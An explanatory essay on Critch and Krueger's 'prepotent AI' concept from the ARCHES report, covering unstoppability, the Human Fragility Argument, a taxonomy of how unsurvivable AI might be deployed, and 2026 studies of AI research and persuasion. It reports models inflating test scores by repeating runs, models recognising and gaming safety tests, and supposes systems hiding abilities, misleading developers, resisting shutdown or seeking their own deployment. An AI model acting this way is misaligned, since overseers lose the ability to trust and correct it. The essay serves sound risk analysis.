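# Prepotent AI: Critch and Krueger's concept of transformative AI that humanity could not stop

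## What Critch and Krueger mean by prepotent AI

Prepotent AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans could neither stop nor undo. The term comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 technical report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on how AI research might raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the report on 30 May, and a revised version followed on 11 June.

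### The report and its aims

In 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length. They thought this was partly because computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work might do, and partly because science fiction had made the subject look unserious. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the problem and wanted to know what technical work it called for. They were not trying to persuade sceptics, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing that extinction is likely. They thought the AI of the time was too limited to threaten humanity. Most of the report covers 29 research directions, each with a scenario in which the work might help and an account of how it might backfire.

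Critch and Krueger use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularize the term, also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have achieved. Critch and Krueger leave those futures out because readers can agree more easily on whether humans have died out than on what makes a surviving civilization a failure. Extinction has unclear cases too, and they leave open whether humanity would have ended if everyone moved into a digital copy of their own mind. Critch explained the choice in an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). He complained that people worried about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for it, so he kept hearing that the navigation of self-driving cars was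 "not really AI safety".

One of Critch and Krueger's aims was to find concepts that would stay useful as AI methods changed, since nobody in 2020 could know which methods would produce the powerful systems of later decades. They therefore defined their central term, prepotent AI, by the AI's effects on the world, so that it applies regardless of how a system works internally.

### The two clauses

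Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent, relative to humanity, if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat (for now, the Earth) in a way that is both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity".

The clause about impact requires a change at least as large as everything humans have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The comparison can only be rough, because no common unit measures farmland, cities and a warmer climate, but the threshold is clearly high enough to exclude many irreversible harms. If an automated fishing fleet wiped out one species of fish, for example, the loss would be permanent but tiny compared with what humans have already done to the seas.

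Unstoppability means that no group of humans alive at the time could reverse or stop the impact, "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement" that they should. The agreement is hypothetical, so an impact can be unstoppable even if nobody objects to it or notices it. Critch and Krueger quote an earlier warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 about machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over.

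The requirement that humanity be unable to stop the transformation is easier to meet than it looks, because altering the transformation does not count as stopping it. Humans might therefore keep a good deal of influence over a prepotent system, and Critch and Krueger allow that they might still "channel or direct the impact in some way". For example, a machine that was remaking the world's coastlines would still be prepotent if people could decide where it put the harbours but could not stop it.

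A system may be harmless when it goes into service and become unstoppable years later. Critch and Krueger treat that later moment as the deployment of a prepotent AI, since humanity loses the same control from then on. Before then, for a period that may be long, the system is already transforming the world but people can still stop it.

Because the definition is relative to humanity, a system can also become prepotent without any change to its code. Critch and Krueger describe a similar case, in which a conflict among humans destroys resources or coordination, and the resulting weakness makes a system already in use deadly. They also extend the idea to rival human groups, which might sign a treaty against AI that would make one group "relatively prepotent" over the other. They do not settle what tools the humans may use. Since the clause concerns ability, the natural reading is that humans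 may use whatever equipment they have, including other AI systems. On that reading, better defences mean that fewer systems are prepotent.

Critch and Krueger deliberately define "AI system" broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate, and whether or not anyone would call the collection an agent. A single chess program qualifies, and so does the group of rival firms' trading programs whose interaction produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A collection can therefore be prepotent even when none of its members is, and each member might be easy to switch off on its own. This definition lets Critch and Krueger later ask whether a whole economy of machines might be prepotent.

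### Transformative AI and superintelligence

Transformative AI, a better-known term from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, means AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that humans could not stop. Critch and Krueger say that transformative AI "roughly corresponds" to the impact clause of their own definition. The match is only rough because their clause sets a higher bar, measuring AI's impact against that of all human activity rather than a single revolution. Little in their report depends on this difference.

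Whether people can stop the change matters far more. Critch and Krueger note that society usually learns to correct a premature deployment by living through its consequences. That would still be possible with an AI that upended the world economy but remained under human control, but not with a prepotent AI, at least for the most important part of its impact.

Critch and Krueger avoid starting from superintelligence, Bostrom's term for an intellect that far exceeds the most capable humans at almost everything, from scientific work to practical wisdom and dealing with other people. First, a system could be dangerous without being superintelligent. It could overwhelm humanity through one narrow strength, such as the speed at which it copies itself, and have no general wisdom at all. They prefer to look for "minimum viable existential risks". Second, Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence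 would probably be unstoppable seem to them to presuppose something close to a rational agent, and a loose collection of decision-making units may not be one. One such argument is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, like resources and self-preservation. Someone who doubts that future AI will pursue goals as a rational agent would can reject Bostrom's premise and still have reason to worry about prepotence.

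By the definitions of the two terms, a superintelligence is not necessarily prepotent, although some short descriptions suggest otherwise. On his web page about the report, Critch calls prepotence "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), also describes it as weaker than superintelligence and more likely to come first. If "weaker" were meant in the logical sense, every AI of those other kinds would be prepotent. But a superintelligence on an isolated computer that people can unplug is not prepotent, and a single AI of human ability need be no harder to stop than a single human. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* raises the question of whether a superintelligence without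 prepotence is a meaningful idea. It is by the definitions, though Bostrom's arguments suggest that such a system might soon become prepotent. Critch's "weaker" makes more sense as a claim that a system can be prepotent with fewer mental abilities than the other labels require. The claim that prepotent AI will probably come first is a forecast rather than part of the definition.

### A machine that people can switch off

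On a literal reading of Critch and Krueger's definition, an AI could be prepotent even if anyone in the room could unplug it, because the second clause is about the "transformative impact of the technology". For example, an AI might help a group of people design a lethal pathogen, which they release before the operators shut the AI down. The epidemic would continue after the shutdown. If it went on to destroy civilization (a smaller outbreak would not meet the definition's size requirement) and no vaccine or quarantine could contain it, the AI would have been prepotent, since no collective of humans could stop or reverse the impact.

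Critch's web page suggests otherwise. It describes prepotent AI as, roughly speaking, globally transformative and "impossible or very difficult to 'turn off' via human-coordinated efforts". The pathogen designer was easy to turn off, so it would not fit this description. The description is also looser than the formal definition, because "very difficult" allows for degrees that the formal definition does not.

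Elsewhere in the report there is some support for leaving the pathogen out. Critch and Krueger set aside "hazardous deliverables", meaning dangerous technologies that AI might help humans to develop, and they name bioweapons as an example. But this limits the scope of their research directions without changing the definition. A footnote is more relevant. In it, they leave open whether system A made the Earth unlivable if it built system B and B did the damage. The question is harder for the pathogen, because the outbreak also depended on humans choosing to release it. Anyone who holds those humans responsible for the whole transformation will deny that the AI's deployment transformed anything. The case therefore depends on how far down a chain of causes an AI's "impact" extends, which the definition does not specify.

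The formal version still seems better for thinking about extinction. People would die from the AI's impact, so a working off switch can give false comfort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disconnecting a model works well when the danger is confined to known hardware, but may achieve little once other people and systems have acted on the model's outputs. Someone must also recognize the danger in time, and the shutdown must not create a worse hazard. Critch and Krueger make similar points about shutdown procedures. Powering down a system does not stop copies that it has already built and started, and cutting the power to an automated aircraft in flight is dangerous. They therefore prefer to think of a "handoff" that passes control safely to humans or to another system.

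Without some limit on which effects are attributed to the AI, however, the formal version would also cover a weak program that happened to print one set of instructions for causing a catastrophe, and it would be odd to call that program "prepotent".

### Humans who could stop it and cannot agree to

The unanimity condition is more problematic because it excludes some situations that might feel much like prepotence to the people living through them. Suppose AI systems run food distribution in most countries in a way that is slowly ruining the soil. People could return to older methods if every government and company switched together, but none does because each fears what it would lose by switching first. These AI systems are not prepotent under the definition, because humans could stop them by acting unanimously.

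The condition separates inability from disagreement. Without it, whether a system was prepotent would depend on election results or on who refused to sign an agreement. Critch and Krueger discuss committees that oversee a single AI, and they suggest that some might require full consensus for a shutdown while others let any member order one. Under the consensus rule, one member could keep the system running, but it would be strange to conclude from this that humanity could not stop it. The condition also makes prepotence more serious, because no agreement people reached afterward would help them stop the system.

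The definition leaves out failures of coordination, which worry Critch and Krueger a great deal. They warn that "just turn it off" works for simple machines but may not work for prepotent or nearly prepotent ones. One reason is that a system might find ways to prevent its own shutdown, which fits the definition. The other is that society might depend on a system so heavily, for food distribution for instance, that shutting it down would not be "politically viable". That obstacle would disappear if everyone agreed to the shutdown. A defender of the definition could reply that if shutdown meant mass starvation, humans would have no meaningful ability to do it. That may be right, but the definition sets no limit on how much harm a shutdown can cause and still count as something people are able to do.

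Critch and Krueger call the extreme case "extinctive AI", which would lead humanity to die out even though people could have prevented it at every point. They place this category strictly between prepotent AI and misaligned prepotent AI, their term for prepotent systems that humanity could not survive. This placement is correct if people could not stop the transformation but could have steered it away from extinction. It is wrong if people could have stopped the transformation but never agreed to, because the AI would then be extinctive without being prepotent. Critch and Krueger say that the category will not be a key focus. That is a little awkward, because Critch argued in the podcast interview that extinction is more likely to come from the side effects of many systems serving many owners, much as pollution does, than from a failure to align any one system.

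Some of these failures can still count under the definition, because if governments fail to agree on preparations now, humanity may be unable to stop a system later. The unanimity condition assumes that humanity suddenly agrees, but not that it has the means to act on that agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a global "Off Switch" for AI as something people have yet to design. Its open questions include whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, what the chain of command would be, and how to influence development abroad. It suggests that one threshold for keeping a model from spreading could be whether opening the model to all would leave the world unable to implement an Off Switch. If a unanimous humanity could not find every copy of a system in time, that system is prepotent, even if a better-prepared humanity might have been able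 to stop it.

### An unstoppable change for the better

The definition does not require an AI to be harmful. An AI that ended war, cured most diseases and kept the climate steady would be prepotent if no one could stop it, and so would an unstoppable AI that kept everyone alive in misery. In the podcast interview, Critch said of a powerful system that "you can imagine it looking after you, but not letting you control it". He used this point to distinguish control from alignment, which concerns whether an AI acts in accordance with human values.

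Some people have proposed building such a guardian on purpose, to protect humanity from other dangers. Rohin Shah, who summarized the interview for the Alignment Newsletter, reports that Critch does not much like the idea because everyone dies if its makers get it wrong, and that he would rather humans kept control of every AI system they deploy. In their report, Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should take the risk when they could build "highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead". This objection would not apply to a guardian that worked, so its strength depends on how likely a prepotent AI is to go wrong in a way that people cannot survive.

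## Why an unstoppable AI might leave the Earth unsurvivable

Nobody has built a prepotent AI, so Critch and Krueger can only argue about what one would do to people. They first argue that such a system could probably exist. Humans are a product of random evolution, and they see no reason why something else couldn't surpass the human ability to control the physical world. They quote the computer scientist Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

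### Three capabilities that could make an AI prepotent

Critch and Krueger describe three capabilities that might each be enough to lead to prepotent AI, and they do not claim that the list is complete. One is technological autonomy, which an AI would have if it could outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. Such an AI might build a prepotent system if the process that sets its priorities led it to. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific work in the physical world until humans could not contend with it. They compare this to how other animals cannot contend with the growth of human industry.

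An AI that replicated fast enough would use up the Earth's physical resources before civilization could intervene. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart to make more viruses. The virus can do this without being cleverer than its host because it only has to get past the immune system, which is a narrow problem. The analogy is a good reason to doubt that prepotence requires general intelligence, but it does not explain how an AI could spread so fast. Every cell a virus infects already contains the machinery for making copies. A program that spread to every data centre on Earth would still run short of chips and electricity unless it could also operate mines, factories and power stations.

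The third capability, social acumen, is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the "highly influential natural language outputs" of one person at a time of geopolitical unrest. The example shows that words can help bring about mass killing. However, Hitler also commanded a party, a police force and an army, and other countries defeated him, so his influence could be stopped.

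Persuasion alone would not make an AI prepotent. If an AI talked everyone into welcoming its rule but people still controlled the power stations, they could stop it if they changed their minds. The AI would become prepotent only once people had given up the means of taking back control.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

Since 2020, when Critch and Krueger judged AI too limited to threaten humanity, researchers have measured parts of technological autonomy and social acumen.

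Much of the evidence on technological autonomy concerns research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method teaches a language model from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not fully solve the task, so the models had trouble both thinking of a good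 idea and carrying it out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D" but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. It cautions that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks with easily checked results, so high scores may reveal little about research as a whole.

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much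 of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Technological autonomy is a far higher bar than these tests, since it means beating all the world's best experts together, in physical engineering as well as software. But if AI is already accelerating AI research, it may approach technological autonomy faster than it used to.

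AI already persuades people better than experts do, at least in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across nearly 19,000 conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. They seem to have done so by supplying more information. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. This fits Critch and Krueger's idea that a system might overwhelm people through one narrow strength. The effect faded, though,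 falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

In the newest study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Kalla thinks survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world.

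None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade a government to hand over its resources. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that AI's persuasive abilities are much harder to measure than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts deception, relationship-building and inventing new ideologies as persuasion, and these seem closer to what social acumen would require than a 14-minute conversation about policy.

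### What counts as misaligned

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. By using survival as the test, they avoid having to decide whose values a system that would transform the whole Earth must follow, and how closely it must follow them, to count as aligned. They abbreviate misaligned prepotent AI as MPAI and also call it unsurvivable AI.

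Critch and Krueger treat the two names as equivalent because they say any AI that humanity could not survive is automatically prepotent. Such an AI would certainly be unstoppable, since people who could reverse the deadly conditions would be able to survive. It is less obvious that its impact would be large enough to count as transformative if it killed every human with a disease and left the forests and oceans alone. The names are equivalent only if the loss of humanity counts as a transformation at least as large as everything humanity has done, which seems reasonable.

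The categories are nested. Every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, but a transformative AI need not be prepotent and a prepotent AI need not be an MPAI. If AI ever passes all three thresholds, it must therefore do so in a fixed order, although it might pass two or all of them at once:

T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI)

Here T is the moment when an AI with the relevant property enters use, or when an AI already in use acquires that property. Once a transformative AI is in use, it will change the Earth enormously, but people may still be able to stop or reverse the change. Once a prepotent AI is in use, people cannot stop or reverse the change, though they may be able to steer it. Once a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) is in use, people can no longer prevent their own extinction.

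People might live for a long time after a system becomes a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI). Suppose automated industry were slowly using up the oxygen in the air. The industry would become an MPAI once nobody could keep the air breathable, perhaps generations before anyone suffocated. Until then, even with a prepotent AI, people would have some chance of keeping the Earth livable.

People might also have the chance to stop an AI that leads to their extinction and never take it, as in the case of extinctive AI. Critch and Krueger call such an extinction "somehow willful", and the Earth may stay habitable throughout. For example, people might come to prefer the company of machines and have fewer and fewer children until nobody was left. "Willful" is a strange word for this, since nobody in the example decides that humanity should end. Critch and Krueger give extinctive AI little attention partly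 because they suspect that prepotent AI may be unsurvivable by default, which would make intermediate cases less important. That reason does not apply to AI that people could have stopped all along.

Critch and Krueger define misalignment in terms of human survival, which has odd results. A prepotent AI that kept ten billion people alive forever under a cruel dictatorship would not count as misaligned, but one that obeyed a doomsday cult's order to kill everyone would, even though it did what its owners wanted. Critch and Krueger say that work less focused on survival might set a different threshold for misalignment and use the name "unsurvivable AI" for what they call misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), which would have been the clearer name from the start.

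The oddity follows from Critch and Krueger's choice to focus on extinction, which is easier to agree on than other failures. In a podcast interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Critch called other terrible outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, "societal-scale risks". He did not want researchers to split over whether any of them was worse than extinction.

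### The Human Fragility Argument

Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI may be unsurvivable by default, based on what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need oxygen, liquid water and digestible food, they can tolerate only a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, and many substances poison them. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where a person would need machines to stay alive. Critch and Krueger infer that most possible future states of the Earth would be deadly to humans.

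By definition, a prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale and people could not stop it. The changes might be harmless at first, but many kinds of change would eventually remove something humans need to survive if they kept accumulating. Any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but there are many routes, so the chance of at least one occurring is much higher. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. They conclude that deploying a prepotent AI without any effort to make it safe would probably leave the Earth unsurvivable.

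Whether most future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable depends on how one counts them. Hardly any possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms would support human life, but that count consists almost entirely of arrangements that could not arise from the Earth as it is now. The planet is already habitable, and many changes would leave it that way. The argument should rest on which states a prepotent AI would be likely to produce, and a comparison with random planets does not establish that.

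The danger also depends on whether the changes would keep accumulating. The smallest transformation that counts as prepotent is as large as everything humans have done to the Earth, and humans have survived that. An AI that made a change of this size and then stopped might leave the planet livable. Critch and Krueger point out that human activity could already destroy the species as a side effect, and they expect changes made by AI to be faster and more varied. This is good reason to worry about a transformation that continues. But prepotence means only that people could not stop the transformation, and it might still end on its own.

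Small risks can add up to a large risk of extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human survival requires 20 independent conditions and a prepotent AI has a 5% chance of violating each one. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so extinction is more likely than survival. If the chance of violating each condition is only 1%, the chance of survival rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Survival and extinction are equally likely at about 3.4% per condition. Critch and Krueger give no figures for these risks, so the argument does not establish which outcome is more likely.

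The result depends just as much on the assumption that the risks are independent. If a single cause would violate either all 20 conditions or none of them, a 5% risk for each leaves a 95% chance of survival. If instead the AI were certain to violate exactly one condition, with each equally likely, the risk for each would still be 5% but nobody would survive. The conditions are probably linked. Heat that dried up rivers would also ruin crops, and an AI trained to protect the air would probably protect the water too. Such links would make survival more likely than 36%. But the chance of survival falls over time. If each condition had an independent 1% risk of being violated in every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

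### Developers do not choose systems at random

The weakest premise is that a prepotent AI would resemble a random draw from all the systems that could exist. Developers choose what an AI learns from, test it and discard versions that behave badly. They also have a commercial interest in keeping their customers alive. A system that came through this process would surely be less likely to remove the oxygen from the air than one picked at random.

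Critch and Krueger largely concede this. They say the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the AI comes, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. Their conclusion covers only a system deployed "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity". That makes it easier to accept but less informative for developers who make some effort and want to know whether it is enough. Critch and Krueger say this question is beyond the scope of their report, and that without a rigorous theory of human safety it is hard to tell how much risk any given effort would remove.

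Selection is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because developers can select only for what they can observe. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Owen and Bye report that the transcripts show both models recognized this would inflate their scores. They are unsure whether it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but developers who rewarded the reported scores would have encouraged it regardless. Human judges are fallible too. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

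These failures were nowhere near as serious as extinction, and researchers caught them by checking. But a prepotent AI might have flaws that did not show up in tests of its weaker predecessors. If it were a collection of systems from many firms, perhaps nobody would have tested them together.

Critch and Krueger cite two bodies of research with opposing implications for whether careful management can keep hazardous technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that serious accidents are a normal result of running them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, Perrow's theory would imply that we should expect catastrophic failures by default. But Critch and Krueger take research on "highly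 reliable organizations", which has covered air traffic control and aircraft carriers, to suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident if they manage them well.

Neither body of research settles the question. Perrow's best-known example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, did not come close to threatening human survival, and frequent accidents do not necessarily make extinction likely. The record of highly reliable organizations covers only a few decades, which is short for judging a technology that people could never switch off. A system with a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year would have about a 97% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. Critch and Krueger ask whether prepotent AI could match a highly reliable organization "over the indefinite future", which is a much harder test than any real organization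 has passed. Reliable organizations can also halt an operation when something looks wrong. People could not halt a prepotent AI, so they would have to steer the transformation or trust the system to keep the Earth within the limits they need to live.

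## How the report sorts the paths to extinction

People could not stop a prepotent AI once it was deployed, so Critch and Krueger focus on how one might come to be deployed. They sort the risks into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the ways a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), one that humanity could not survive, might be deployed. Tier 2 covers social conditions that make this more likely. For example, a race between two companies belongs in Tier 2 because it may lead one of them to skip a safety test, though the race itself kills nobody.

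### Four questions about the developers

To classify the deployment of an MPAI, Critch and Krueger ask up to four yes-or-no questions about the people who built it. They ask them in a fixed order and stop at the first yes:

- Was no single team primarily responsible for developing the system? If so, this is uncoordinated development (type 1a).
- Did the team fail to recognize that the system was prepotent or would become so? If so, this is unrecognized prepotence (1b).
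- Did the team fail to recognize that the system was misaligned or would become so? If so, this is unrecognized misalignment (1c).
- Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? If so, this is involuntary deployment (1d).

If all four answers are no, the developers knowingly allowed the deployment, and it counts as voluntary (1e).

In their example of uncoordinated development, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks one key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies the missing ability, and Group A's system finds it, uses it and becomes prepotent. Nobody has tried to make the combination safe, so by the Human Fragility Argument it would probably be unsurvivable. Members of both groups might even see the danger and carry on because their own incentives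 favour it, as countries do with carbon emissions.

Critch and Krueger warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in this way. Their remedy is careful, widely respected assessment of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. That would be a huge job, since a thousand published tools form 499,500 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

Teams of AI agents are a small-scale analogy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where catching nearly every case conflicted with keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs.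 With the two least capable models, the gap was only about one and five points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice harm or try to fix it, and these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across all five models. This diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles.

Nothing in the experiment was close to prepotent, and each team had a manager and shared goals. The most reliable fix was to write down safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of safety. Group A and Group B have nobody above them who could appoint someone to that role.

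A single team might release a prepotent system without assessing it properly, or release a weaker one and not notice when it becomes prepotent. Either way, the team has designed its safety measures for a less powerful system, so it has probably missed any misalignment too. Critch and Krueger call for a rigorous scientific theory of when a system is or might become prepotent. The theory would have to allow for systems that hide their abilities, which can happen without any intention to deceive. For example, if developers discard every system that displays a dangerous ability, they will tend to keep systems whose dangerous abilities do not show.

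Tests are also becoming harder to interpret because models can recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this a key issue for evaluations, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that it could mask dangerous capabilities. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness of testing in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the American level. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. None of this shows that any model is prepotent, and a model that recognizes a test may not be hiding anything. But when a model fails to show a dangerous ability in a test, developers can no longer safely assume that it lacks that ability.

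In unrecognized misalignment, a team knows or suspects that its system is prepotent but overestimates how well it is aligned. The team might have built such a system on purpose, hoping to improve the world permanently. The system might mislead its developers about its alignment, as well as about its prepotence. Critch and Krueger say that avoiding this mistake requires a rigorous discipline for aligning powerful systems and for detecting misalignment in those already in use.

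In cases of involuntary deployment, the developers understand the danger but cannot prevent the deployment. Someone might accidentally release a system that a well-meaning team is studying and suspects is an MPAI, which Critch and Krueger compare to a nuclear meltdown. Hackers might steal the code, or an army or terrorist group might seize it. The system might also develop the goal of being deployed and find a way to achieve it. A system can also become an MPAI after a deliberate release, through interactions that its developers failed to control or because a war leaves humanity too weak to survive its effects. The proposed remedy is to help well-meaning developers recognize and prevent harmful uses of their inventions, but this is vague given how much problems such as theft and war differ.

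Finally, developers might release an MPAI voluntarily out of indifference, malice or confusion. Indifferent developers might pursue a goal that inevitably causes human extinction as a side effect. A malicious army or terrorist group might build an MPAI to threaten its enemies, mistakenly hoping to control it. Morally confusing arguments, perhaps from an AI, might persuade developers who normally care about human welfare to release an MPAI. The remedy is to keep misguided people from developing or deploying powerful AI, and some of the same precautions would protect careful developers against theft.

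### Mixed cases and missing actors

Every MPAI deployment falls under exactly one type, because each question splits the remaining cases in two and the last type includes all the cases left. Critch and Krueger can therefore call their decision tree exhaustive without knowing how future AI will work. But any four yes-or-no questions would give the same guarantee, so being exhaustive does not show that these categories are the most useful ones. The tree covers only MPAI, so it leaves out extinctions that people could have prevented at every point.

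The order of the questions determines where mixed cases go. A team that misses both prepotence and misalignment falls under unrecognized prepotence, because that question comes first. Using the estimated risk of unrecognized misalignment (1c) to judge how often teams misjudge alignment would therefore give too low a figure. A case's type can also obscure the easiest remedy. If hackers release a prepotent system that its developers wrongly believe is aligned, the case counts as unrecognized misalignment, even though better security would have prevented the release.

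One of Critch and Krueger's examples of voluntary deployment, an army that builds an MPAI and hopes to control it, fits that category poorly. The army presumably does not expect the system to kill everyone. If so, it has not recognized that the system is unsurvivable, and the case belongs under unrecognized misalignment.

All four questions concern developers because Critch and Krueger were writing for them, but somebody else may make the decisive mistake. A government might seize a system and deploy it despite the developers' warnings. This would count as involuntary deployment, as a theft by hackers would, though preventing it might require a change in the law rather than better security. If the developers gave in to official pressure, it would be unclear whether they had given permission voluntarily. It is also easy to overlook users, who might give a system control of machinery that its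 developers never meant it to run. The questions would still be about what the developers knew and allowed.

### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. They label each arrangement by the number of human stakeholders, then the number of AI systems. One person with one AI assistant is single/single delegation. One person directing several systems is single/multi, a committee in charge of one system is multi/single, and rival companies whose systems interact are multi/multi. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organized well enough to act as one.

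Most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with single/single delegation, in which one stakeholder delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger doubted that this arrangement would last. Their multiplicity thesis holds that once a stakeholder can delegate effectively to a powerful system, others will soon have incentives to share control of it or copy its capabilities. Outsiders will want a say in how such an influential system is used, and its creators may disagree among themselves. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival researchers will try to reproduce what they have seen.

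The thesis is about incentives, so it does not guarantee that one system will become many. A government might restrict access, or the system might be too expensive to copy. But if copies spread, solving alignment for one user and one system could make the world more dangerous, because each customer might get an AI that served them well while nobody had studied how these systems would affect one another. Critch and Krueger therefore separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Work on single/single delegation should help researchers understand larger groups, but deploying the results too early could do harm.

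To illustrate the danger, Critch and Krueger imagine that within ten years half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. There is some reason for optimism about human coordination in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. In the First World War, however, military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent AI will follow. They argue for working on multi/multi delegation before the world needs it, which seems right, because the ozone layer can recover after a late agreement but nobody could reverse the effects of a prepotent AI.

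### Conditions that make the mistakes more likely

Critch and Krueger list four Tier 2 conditions and, unlike with Tier 1, do not claim that the list is complete. One of these, development races, can contribute to all five Tier 1 types. Teams competing for wealth or power may move resources from safety to performance, which makes uncoordinated development, unrecognized prepotence and unrecognized misalignment more likely. Haste also makes security harder to arrange, which raises the risk of involuntary deployment. A military or terrorist group that is losing might deploy its system voluntarily in a desperate attempt to defeat its rivals. Critch and Krueger want measures that reduce the incentive to take such risks.

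If AI systems displace most people from the economy, people may lose the power to bid for their own survival. Critch and Krueger link this condition to uncoordinated AI development, and they want ways to keep both humans and human-aligned AI economically relevant.
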